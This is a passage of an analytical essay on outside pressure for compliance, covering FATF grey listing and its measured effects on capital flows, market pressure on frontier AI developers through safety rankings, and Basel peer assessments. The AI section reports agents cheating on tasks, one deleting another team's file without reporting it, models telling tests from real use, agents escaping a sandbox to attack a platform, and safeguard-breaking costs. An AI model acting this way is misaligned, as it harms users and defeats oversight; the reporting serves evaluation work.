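Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the grey list. The FATF added Monaco in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but evaluators still had to visit and confirm them, according to Tanti's *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). The FATF removed Monaco in October 2026, after 28 months. At the same meeting, it warned Vietnam, which had been on the list since June 2023, about slow reform, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

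The final visit is meant to make real reform the easiest way off the list. It probably works better than the published capital ratios in East Asia did, because outsiders come and check. But the evaluators check agreed actions at one moment, and a government can complete them and then let enforcement weaken. In Lagarda and Verastegui's history of listings, about thirty countries and territories came off a FATF list after 2000 and later went back on one. Myanmar, Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines have each been listed three times. Backsliding may explain some of these returns, but the FATF also revised its standards in 2012 and then put more weight on results, so a country whose enforcement hadn't changed could fail its next evaluation.

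### Banks as unofficial enforcers

The political scientist Julia Morse has given the fullest explanation of how a list that demands so little could have so much influence. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) calls the mechanism "unofficial market enforcement". Banks have little commercial reason to look for dirty money. A FATF listing gives them a shared reference point, because each bank knows that its competitors and regulator have seen the same list. Foreign banks then scrutinise payments from the listed country more closely, which makes those payments slower and more expensive. Local banks notice first, followed by companies that borrow or trade abroad, and they press the finance ministry and the central bank for the laws the FATF wants.

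*Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a former US Treasury official's review of Morse's book, identifies an unusual strength of this arrangement. A listed government can't lobby the FATF to withdraw its instructions to banks, because the FATF never gave any. In Morse's case studies of Thailand and the Philippines, local banks and industry groups campaigned for new laws. She also argues that the list is credible because it rests on technical expertise and because the FATF has some independence from its most powerful members. At least eighteen official allies of the United States have appeared on the list. The European Commission tried to issue a similar list in 2019 but failed.

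Morse backs the case studies with statistics. She found that listed countries became more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF requires. This is good evidence that governments respond to the list, but not that banks do, because a government might pass the law out of fear of a penalty that never comes. To test whether banks respond, she used quarterly data on cross-border lending from the Bank for International Settlements. Between 2010 and 2015, listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in a country's cross-border bank liabilities, which are roughly what its banks and companies owe to banks abroad. In the median country, the same measure fell by about 10% between 2007 and 2009, during the global financial crisis. If Morse's figure is right, the FATF can inflict a very heavy penalty by listing a country, even though it has no legal powers.

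### The case that the penalty is a myth

In *The Limits of Enforcement in Global Financial Governance*, Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance (2024) reran Morse's analysis and found that the result depended on which countries were in the sample. Morse's model controlled for inflation, growth, public debt and several other variables, and a country dropped out wherever one of these figures was missing. That left only ten of the 47 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 quarterly observations.

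Removing the controls while keeping the same ten listed countries hardly changed the estimated fall in bank liabilities, so the controls were not producing it. When the countries that had dropped out were then added back, the estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3%, too small to tell apart from zero.

Next they extended the data to 2020 and added portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid to bank liabilities. They used a newer method that compares each group of countries listed at the same time with countries the FATF never listed. They found no statistically significant effect on any of the four financial flows.

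To find out why, they interviewed compliance staff, including some at companies that sell background checks to banks. A large bank may screen its customers against hundreds of lists from governments, the United Nations and private organisations, and these often disagree. The EU, for example, still identifies high-risk countries of its own, as the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains. Banks also buy detailed data on individual clients. If a bank can look up who really owns a company and which politicians the owner is related to, knowing that the company is in a grey-listed country adds little. The data companies said their software gave the FATF's lists no special weight. The questionnaire that large banks use to vet one another has 107 questions, none of them about the lists.

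Case-Ruchala and Nance call the feared penalty a "rational myth", a sociological term for a procedure that people accept because it looks technical and well designed, without checking whether it works as they think. Governments expect a listing to hurt, so they pass laws to avoid being listed. Other governments see those laws and conclude that the list must be powerful.

This seriously challenges Morse's 14%, but it does not show that listing has no effect. With the newer method, the central estimate is a fall of about 10% in quarterly bank liabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%. Morse's figure is well within that range. Few countries join the list in any one quarter, so the method has little data to work with, and Case-Ruchala and Nance are cautious about treating their result as proof that listing causes no harm.

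The interviews help explain how a listing could have little effect, but there were only seven, mostly with people at American or other Western institutions. One of the data companies does include FATF listings in its country risk scores. Even if a listing has only a modest weight in a score, it can matter to a country where banks are already close to ending their business.

### Two billion dollars a quarter

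Lagarda and Verastegui agree with Morse, but they find a smaller penalty. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which spent time on the grey list, mostly between 2005 and 2022. They measure the money entering and leaving each country every quarter as a share of that quarter's GDP, using balance-of-payments records, foreign exchange data and the messages banks send each other to make payments.

Their first approach asks whether a country's inflows around the time of listing differ from what one would otherwise expect. In simplified form:

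inflow = country average + quarter average + δ × *z* + controls

The variable *z* is 1 in the quarters around a listing, from one to three on either side, and 0 otherwise. The country average accounts for some countries always attracting more money, and the quarter average accounts for good and bad times in the world economy. Machine-learning methods choose the controls from a long list of candidates, which leaves researchers less room to pick the ones that give the answer they want. The change associated with listing, δ, is estimated at between −1.3% and −2.6% of quarterly GDP for bank payments and capital inflows.

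The second approach measures the change in a country's inflows at the moment of publication. It fits one line to inflows in the year before the listing and another to the year after, then takes the gap between them at the listing date. Bank inflows drop by 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43%. When the FATF removes a country, inflows jump back by only 40 to 70% of that drop.

For an economy with a quarterly GDP of $100 billion, the figures are as follows:

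| | Share of quarterly GDP | Amount per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lower inflows in the quarters around the listing | 1.3 to 2.6% | $1.3 to 2.6 billion |
| Sudden drop on publication | 1.25 to 1.43% | $1.25 to 1.43 billion |
| Recovery on removal, at 40 to 70% of the sudden drop | 0.5 to 1.0% | $0.5 to 1.0 billion |

The recovery percentage applies to the sudden drop, not to the larger range in the first row, so it doesn't mean that a country that lost $2.6 billion gets up to $1.8 billion back. Bank payments and capital inflows overlap, so their losses can't be added together. Much of the lost inflow is loans and investment, so the economy does not become poorer by the full amount.

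Lagarda and Verastegui think the drop comes from software. Many banks keep a table of country risk in their payment systems and usually update it only when the FATF publishes its lists. After an update, a payment that used to go through automatically may wait for an employee to examine it. Some banks decide that the country is no longer worth the extra work and close their correspondent accounts, which banks use to make payments for each other abroad. Opening new ones later takes time and money, which would explain the incomplete recovery. The number of foreign banks sending payments to a country shrinks after listing and partly recovers around removal. But Lagarda and Verastegui infer the role of the software mainly from the timing, and the compliance staff whom Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed described something quite different.

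The timing evidence is fairly strong. Lagarda and Verastegui ran 500 tests in which they pretended that countries had joined the list at other FATF meetings. These false listings produced drops close to zero, far smaller than the real ones. Oil prices and American interest rates did not jump at the real listing dates either. These tests make it unlikely that the FATF's calendar or some worldwide shock explains the result. They can't rule out bad news specific to one country, such as a banking scandal that breaks in the same quarter as its listing.

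The first approach is less convincing. With only the country and quarter averages in the model, listing has no statistically significant effect on bank or capital inflows. When American interest rates are added, the effect on capital inflows is about 0.5% of quarterly GDP, and it grows to more than 2.3% with further controls. It is strange that American interest rates make a difference, because they are the same for every country in a given quarter and the quarter average should already account for them. Other controls have missing data, so adding them may change the set of countries, much as it did in Morse's model. A rerun on a common set of countries and years gave the same general pattern, but with less precise estimates. It seems safest to rely on the sudden drop of a little over 1% and to treat 2.6% as an upper estimate.

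### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies of the effects of listing gave conflicting answers. Robert Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used monthly data from SWIFT, the network that carries most messages about international payments. They found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. At the IMF, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) introduced machine learning to this research and found that investment from abroad fell after listing, by very different amounts in different countries. Lagarda and Verastegui built on both papers, so the older estimates are best read as earlier stages of the same work, not as independent evidence for the same conclusion.

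The three main studies differ in more than their results:

| | Morse | Case-Ruchala and Nance | Lagarda and Verastegui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2015 | 2000–2020 | Mostly 2005–2022 |
| Main measure | Bank liabilities | Bank liabilities, investment and aid | Inflows as a share of GDP |
| When a country counts as listed | While it is on the list | From its first listing onwards | In the quarters around each listing |
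| Effect | About −14% | None that is statistically significant | −1.3 to −2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Annual data can hide a short shock. Suppose a country normally receives $5 billion a quarter, joins the list in October and receives $1.3 billion less in the last quarter of the year. Quarterly figures show a fall of 26%, while annual figures show a fall of 6.5%, which is hard to tell from normal variation. This helps explain why early studies found so little, and it affects the annual investment and aid figures in Case-Ruchala and Nance. It can't explain their disagreement with Morse over bank liabilities, because both sides had quarterly data.

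Anticipation also makes the effect look smaller. More than half a year passes between the evaluators' visit and the plenary, and often another year before a listing. Some banks will have heard the bad news and reduced their business by then, so comparing the months just before the listing with the months just after would miss those reductions. Lagarda and Verastegui find a slightly larger drop in bank inflows when they measure from the first public announcement (1.55% of quarterly GDP) than from the listing itself (1.25%). However, banks that leave because an evaluation has revealed weak controls may be reacting to the controls themselves, and would perhaps have left without any list.

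The estimated effect of listing can depend on how a study defines a listed country. The method that Case-Ruchala and Nance used can't account for removal from the list, so a country that spent two years on it counts as listed for the rest of the period. If its inflows recover after removal, the recovery dilutes the estimated effect. For this reason they looked mainly at the first four years, where they still found no significant effect. Counting only the quarters around a listing avoids the dilution, but it leaves out the later years on the list, when banks might return or more of them might leave.

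Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, because a debt built up over years changes more slowly than the flow of new lending. Suppose foreign banks are owed $40 billion. If a listing cuts new lending by $1.3 billion in one quarter, the debt is about 3% smaller than it would have been, and the gap would widen if the shortfall lasted. That is close to the 2 to 3% that Case-Ruchala and Nance found in the full sample and dismissed as negligible. The same listing can therefore look important in data on new lending and negligible in data on total debt. The most plausible reading is that a listing does reduce the money coming in, by much less than 14% of bank liabilities, and that the effect is largest in countries that rely heavily on foreign banks.

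### New laws, uncertain results

None of these researchers doubts that listed governments change their laws, but almost nobody has managed to measure whether criminals launder less money as a result. Morse acknowledges that her book does not test this and calls the question crucial for further research. Lagarda and Verastegui can't separate lawful from criminal money in their data, but they point out that the total falls so much that some of the lost money must be lawful.

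Lower bank inflows might not mean that less dirty money is arriving, because it can also travel by cryptocurrency or through hawala, an informal system in which brokers settle transfers among themselves without moving money through a bank. Zerden is similarly concerned that better compliance by banks may push criminals towards channels that regulators watch less closely.

The little direct evidence that exists is discouraging. In the experiments behind *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked firms around the world to help them set up untraceable companies. Mentioning the FATF's rules in the request did not significantly change how many firms followed those rules. Firms in rich countries were among the worst offenders, although those countries have the most influence over the FATF and their banks are supposed to enforce its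 lists.

Listing hurts poorer countries more. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that it cuts bank inflows by about 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 0.9% in advanced ones. For capital inflows, the figures are 2.5% and 1.2%. A foreign bank may earn so little in a small, poor country that a few extra hours of checking each week wipe out the profit, and the country may have only a few other banks to turn to. Louis de Koker and colleagues (2023) also found that countries received less development aid and World Bank lending while listed, but Case-Ruchala and Nance could not reproduce the fall in World Bank aid with their newer method.

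The FATF is aware of this problem, and has said in its statements since October 2022 that its standards do not call for banks to cut off whole classes of customers. But it cannot stop banks from doing so. Any effect the list has comes from banks making their own decisions, and those can include leaving Laos or Haiti without the FATF's approval.

A government under this pressure may also care more about getting off the list than about reform. Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while doing real economic damage. The repeated listings fit that argument, although changing standards may account for some of them. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last almost six years, puts more weight on whether a country's controls work in practice. That should make reforms on paper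 a less reliable way off the list, but it may also keep the countries with the fewest trained investigators on it longest.

### When fear is enough

A government has to decide whether to reform before it knows what a listing would cost. Its decision therefore depends on the penalty it expects, and the real one could be much smaller. The earlier condition for compliance, *c* < *p* × *L*, needs one more term:

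*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of reform, *p* is the chance of being listed without reform, *q* is the government's estimate of the chance that banks will react to a listing, and *L* is the damage if they do. Suppose a finance minister is sure that the country will be listed unless it reforms (*p* = 1). The minister has read the sceptics and thinks there is only a 30% chance that banks will react, which would cost the economy $1 billion. The expected loss without reform is 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million. A $200 million package of laws and training is therefore worth it, even though the minister thinks banks probably won't react.

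On the same figures, a crackdown that would cost the country's best-connected banks $800 million is not worth it. Fear of an uncertain penalty can lead a government to pass new laws and staff its agency better, but rarely to confront powerful people. That would produce roughly what the studies find, which is many new laws and little evidence of less crime.

The fear that banks will react to a listing can last a long time because few governments ever test it. A government that reforms early never finds out whether the banks would have reacted. Even after a listing, it is hard for a government to tell how much of the damage to its inflows came from the listing, because inflows also move with commodity prices, elections and interest rates. The governments with most to lose may also reform in time to stay off the list, leaving researchers to study the countries that had least to fear. A small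 measured effect of listing would then understate how much the threat achieves.

If a country is listed and little happens, its government lowers its estimate of *q* and fears the list less. Even if the damage is real, the country gains less from reform after it is listed. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that reform before a listing protects inflows worth about 1.25 to 1.43% of quarterly GDP, while leaving the list wins back only around 0.8%. The threat also means little to a country that international banks already avoid. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years, and sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks. Better data on individual clients could weaken the fear everywhere, if banks came to rely on it and governments noticed that banks had stopped paying attention to the list.

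Vietnam has been on the grey list for more than three years, after an earlier spell from 2010 to 2014. It trades heavily abroad and has plenty to lose if foreign banks reduce their business there. Its slow progress suggests either that its government can tolerate being listed, or that the remaining reforms would hurt it more than the listing does.

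## Market pressure on frontier AI developers

Several organisations now publish rankings of AI developers or their models by safety. But a low rank makes a developer safer only if customers, investors or suppliers trust the ranking and act on it. The developer must also depend on those groups and have no easier option of only appearing safer.

### What the rankings measure

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of these rankings. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected documents and survey answers on nine companies and sorted them under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, giving each indicator whatever weight they thought right, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that they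 tell the truth.

SaferAI scores only companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who produced its 2025 scores, note that they checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and that a company might not follow its framework.

Other rankings come from testing the models. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It contains results from 17 benchmarks, or sets of tests. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) cheats by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this benchmark has 25 scenarios and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using,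 and finished without reporting it.

The cheating rate is an average over the scenarios:

cheating rate = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₅) / 25

where each *r* is the share of runs in one scenario in which the agent cheated. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 1/25, or 4%. That is about what Anthropic's newest models scored, so a single scenario can noticeably change a model's rank. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

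*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make them reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

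Four developers appear in all of these rankings. The SaferAI scores below are from an earlier round of its ratings, as given in a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces:

| | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Safety framework, SaferAI | Cheating rate of a recent model, Gray Swan | Cost of breaking the safeguards, FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Safeguards held |
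| OpenAI | C | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Safeguards held |
| Google | C | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | Under $300 |
| xAI | F | 18% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Under $300 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Google and xAI in every column. The agreement between the first two columns means little because the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence when it grades frameworks. The agreement between documents and tests is more meaningful, since a well-written framework can't by itself stop an agent from cheating.

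A grade for a whole company can still mislead someone choosing a model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than any other model, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Google's newest models were also among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business readers that the institute's grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

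There are also reasons to doubt the tests. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less than five months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate. Its newer models may well behave better, but 25 scenarios are too few to rule out another such incident.

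A check by an organization with no commercial interest in the results would help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions to measure cheating. The institute counts actions that go beyond the permitted scope or break an explicit rule, and treats the results as a lower bound because the monitor misses some cases. Gray Swan uses a different set of tasks, so its rates are not directly comparable with the institute's.

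The rankings are credible enough to show that xAI is far behind, but not to show how the leading developers compare with each other. There is also no single list that everyone watches. Morse considered such a list part of the FATF's influence over banks. A company buying AI can choose among several rankings, and a developer can advertise whichever one rates it best.

### What developers did after a bad score

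Meta may have responded to its low grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its grade rose from D to D+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, after it published a more detailed framework. It also moved from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the institute notes that five developers, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Those deadlines would have given Meta a reason to improve its framework even without the grade.

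xAI went the other way. Its grade fell from D to F, and for the first time since the index began it did not answer the institute's survey. Its reasons are unknown, but refusing costs a company very little, whereas a country that refuses to cooperate with the FATF risks the black list.

SaferAI's scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind changed by at most one percentage point between the earlier round and the 2025 study. The companies may have needed more time to revise their frameworks, but the first round of scores evidently did not lead them to quickly copy the best parts of one another's frameworks.

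Anthropic's grade did not fall either when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It stayed at C+, although the institute's experts criticised the decision and the institute recommends reversing it. OpenAI, which also loosened its pause pledge, slipped from C+ to C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

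### What customers would pay for

Customers have a financial reason to care about some of these scores. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and spends $50 on repairs each time the agent cheats. Repairs would cost $400 a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% and $4,000 a day at Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.60 more per task for GPT-6.2 Astra. Everyday work probably offers fewer chances to cheat than the test scenarios, so the real difference may be smaller.

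The same firm has much less reason to care whether its model would help a stranger make a chemical weapon. Gray Swan also tests this, and single attempts to get past the chemical safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. But such an attack would mostly harm other people, and the firm's repair bill would not change. Customer pressure should therefore reduce the faults that hurt customers but do little about catastrophic misuse, which safety frameworks are mainly meant to address.

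The record on cheating is compatible with this. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but Anthropic released both models before the tracker existed, so a public ranking can't explain the improvement. Anthropic may have wanted a more reliable product, or it may have been worried about what cheating leads to. Its own research in August found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

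Customers would care more about harm to others if they had to pay for it. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or those that buy them should be accountable. Until that is settled, each side can hope that the other will check the systems.

Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because of its safety policy. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the opposite of the pressure expected in finance, where counterparties are supposed to punish lax standards by walking away. An army's needs are unusual, so the case is weak evidence of how hospitals or insurance companies would act, but it shows that government procurement can discourage safety limits as well as encourage them.

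### What investors did with the warnings

In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day (Direct Message News, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*).

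The sale shows that a developer can mention the end of humanity in its prospectus and still raise a huge amount of money, but not that investors ignore safety. Anthropic has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, and some investors may have bought its shares partly for that reason. The warning also contained little news, because companies list every risk they can think of in case shareholders sue over one that they left out. To learn whether safety affects what investors will pay, researchers would have to compare developers, or watch how a share price moves when a ranking comes out. They can now track Anthropic's share price in this way, and could start with how it moved after the company announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next model.

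A more basic reason for shareholders to spend too little on safety is that they can lose no more than they invested. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might be able to spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would bankrupt the company and cost the world $10 trillion.

benefit to the public = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

benefit to shareholders = 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

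The measure's benefit to the public is ten times its cost, but its benefit to shareholders is only half its cost. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That would give the public better information, but it would not change the measure's costs or benefits to shareholders.

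A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose much more from such a disaster than its stake in one developer, so it has a reason to press for safety, but it would have few votes at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control indefinitely through a special class of share. Such control would also help the founders spend more on safety than investors would like.

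### Who has something developers need

The need for computing power is probably the most obvious source of market pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company had on hand before the share sale. Anthropic can't build frontier models without its suppliers, and it will need a great deal of revenue or new capital to pay them.

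Anthropic and its suppliers depend on each other. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one customer can't easily replace that customer, and gets paid only if the customer keeps growing. This financial dependence may push developers to go faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI systems to improve the next ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

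The size of the customer is the main difference from banking. A business will drop a risky customer when

profit from the customer < *s* × *F*

where *s* is the chance that a regulator penalises the business for keeping the customer, and *F* is the size of the penalty. Take a bank that earns $1 million a year from handling payments for a small listed country. If it sees a 1% chance of a $500 million fine, the expected penalty is $5 million, and it closes the accounts. A cloud provider that earns $5 billion a year from a leading developer would laugh at the same risk. At a 1% chance, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion to change its decision.

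Banks therefore have their own reason to avoid listed countries, since they can face enormous fines at home for letting dirty money through. For most AI customers and suppliers, *s* is close to zero, because no regulator penalises a company for doing business with a developer that has an F. The formula also implies that market pressure would hit small developers first, much as listing seems to hurt poor countries most. A supplier could give up Cohere or Mistral more easily than OpenAI.

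Insurers have limited influence over the leading developers. A company with $131 billion can pay most ordinary claims itself, and a catastrophe would exceed any policy an insurer could offer. Insurance also encourages care only when the premium depends on the risk. If an insurer excludes all claims that involve AI, a careful developer gets no better terms than a careless one.

Governments can deny developers access to a market altogether. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The order was an exercise of legal power, not a market reaction.

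### Better conduct or better documents

How a developer can raise its score depends on the ranking. In SaferAI's ranking, a company can do so by editing its framework. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Another company could gain points by appointing someone and describing the job in its framework, even if that person had no power to stop a release. Companies could gain the most in how they organise responsibility for risk, where the median was 20% but a company that copied its competitors' best passages would score 75%. A company can make these promises in writing without solving any technical problem.

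A risk officer with real authority might prevent a bad decision, and employees and journalists can hold a company to a written commitment. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. A higher SaferAI score is a reason to check whether a company behaves better, but it does not show that it does.

The AI Safety Index includes both safety test results and documents, and a developer can earn some credit by answering the survey or publishing a whistleblower policy. Because the experts grade mostly on what companies disclose, a secretive company with good practices could score lower than an open one with mediocre practices.

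When someone else tests a model, its developer has a much harder time improving the result through words alone. To lower the model's cheating rate, the developer has to change how the model behaves, at least in situations that resemble the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also collects new attacks through public competitions, which makes its tests harder to prepare for. In the latest competition, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded.

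However, these tests cover only the model. They don't show whether the developer protects its model weights, would halt training if a model became too dangerous, or already uses an untested system internally. The Seoul commitments are mainly about those decisions, which outsiders mostly have to judge from documents.

### Recruitment and political risk

A bad reputation might hurt a developer even if its sales don't suffer. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Good researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so developers depend on them more than on any single customer. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI research evidently care about safety, but they did not threaten to leave the companies with the worst grades.

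Employees may also have less influence in future. If Anthropic gets AI systems to do most of the work of improving AI, it will need fewer researchers, and a resignation will do it less harm. Recruitment is therefore likely to constrain developers less once their models are more dangerous than it does now.

As for political risk, Washington's treatment of developers in 2026 did not follow the rankings. The Commerce Department suspended a model from the company with the best grade, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Officials were worried about what the most capable models could do, whoever had made them. xAI, which received an F in July, signed the White House accord in September alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer might still fear that a scandal would lead to stricter laws, but those laws would also bind its competitors, so it would bear only part of the harm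 from its bad reputation.

### Who could do what banks do

Cloud providers and chip makers are most like the banks, because there are few of them and developers need what they sell. They would not voluntarily enforce a safety standard against customers worth billions. A government could require them to obtain a recent outside assessment of a developer before supplying computing power for a large training run, and could inspect their records of these sales. Frequent inspection matters more than enormous fines. In the example above, a cloud provider that was certain to be caught would give up the sale for any fine above $5 billion, but with a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion. Google would be hard to reach this way, since it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

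Banks could also put pressure on AI developers as customers. Supervisors already expect banks to manage the risks of outside suppliers, and could also require them to check a developer's safety record before relying on its models. Health and energy regulators could do the same. Each of these customers is small compared with a leading developer, but together they make up a valuable market. With a common rule, none of them would have to give up a better model while its competitors kept it. The rule would have to cover risks to the public explicitly, because a bank would otherwise check only for cheating and data leaks.

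Government agencies could write the same conditions into their own contracts without regulating anyone else. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they would also have to promise not to penalise a developer for the limits it sets.

Insurers could help if the law required developers to carry insurance, as many countries require for nuclear power stations. The required amount would have to be large enough to matter to a company with over $100 billion, and insurers would need access to the models to charge careless developers more. Otherwise a developer would treat the premium as a routine expense.

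## Peer assessment among banking regulators

Banking regulators check each other's rules for departures from the Basel standards, rather than relying only on investors to notice them. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which experts from some member countries review the rules of another and publish a grade. A bad grade carries no fine or loss of market access, so the results give a fairly good idea of what criticism from peers can achieve by itself.

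### How an assessment works

An assessment takes about a year. Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the Committee's secretary general picks a team leader, usually a member of the Committee or someone of similar rank. The secretariat then chooses the assessors from the staff of other members and observers. A team reviewing the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets typically has six assessors, all independent of the country under review.

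The country's own regulator first fills in a self-assessment. An assessor then compares the national rules with the Basel text line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. A second assessor reviews the flags and removes any that concern only wording and would not matter in practice. Only binding rules count, so a country gets no credit for guidance that its banks are free to ignore. The team discusses the remaining flags with the regulator and can also meet the country's banks without the regulator present.

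Next the team works out how much each deviation matters, using data from a sample of banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100 under its national rules, but would have risk-weighted assets of 110 under the Basel text:

ratio under national rules = 12 / 100 = 12.0%

ratio under the Basel text = 12 / 110 = 10.9%

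The deviation makes the bank look better by 1.1 percentage points. If a deviation has little effect today, the team asks whether it could plausibly become important within three years. The assessors use their judgement for deviations that can't be quantified, such as a missing rule on who must approve a bank's risk model.

Adding up each deviation's effect can give the wrong total because of the output floor, which is 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated under the standardised approach. For example, a bank's own model might give risk-weighted assets of 77. The correct standardised figure is 110, but two lenient national rules each take 5 off it, leaving 100. The floor is then 72.5, so the bank uses its 77. Correcting either rule alone raises the floor to 76.1, which is still below 77, so the bank's capital requirement stays the same. Correcting both raises the floor to 79.8, and the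 bank needs more capital. The assessors therefore remove all the deviations at once when they decide on the overall grade.

There are four grades, which the team gives to each component of the standard and to the country's rules as a whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
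| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer, since readers could easily take "materially non-compliant" to be worse than "non-compliant". The new name also sounds milder. The overall grade should generally be no more than one step above the worst component's grade, although the team can depart from this if it explains why.

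The country can improve its grade before it is published. The team takes account of any correction that the country has made final by a cut-off date about three months before publication. The country may give its banks up to about six more months to adjust. It can also ask to move the cut-off, ordinarily by no more than three months, if that would produce a materially better rule.

A separate review team of three or four people then checks the draft, mainly to see whether the grades are in proportion to the findings. The Committee approves the report by consensus at a meeting where the assessed country can comment but takes no part in the decision. The published report includes the country's response. If some members still disagree, a footnote records their view.

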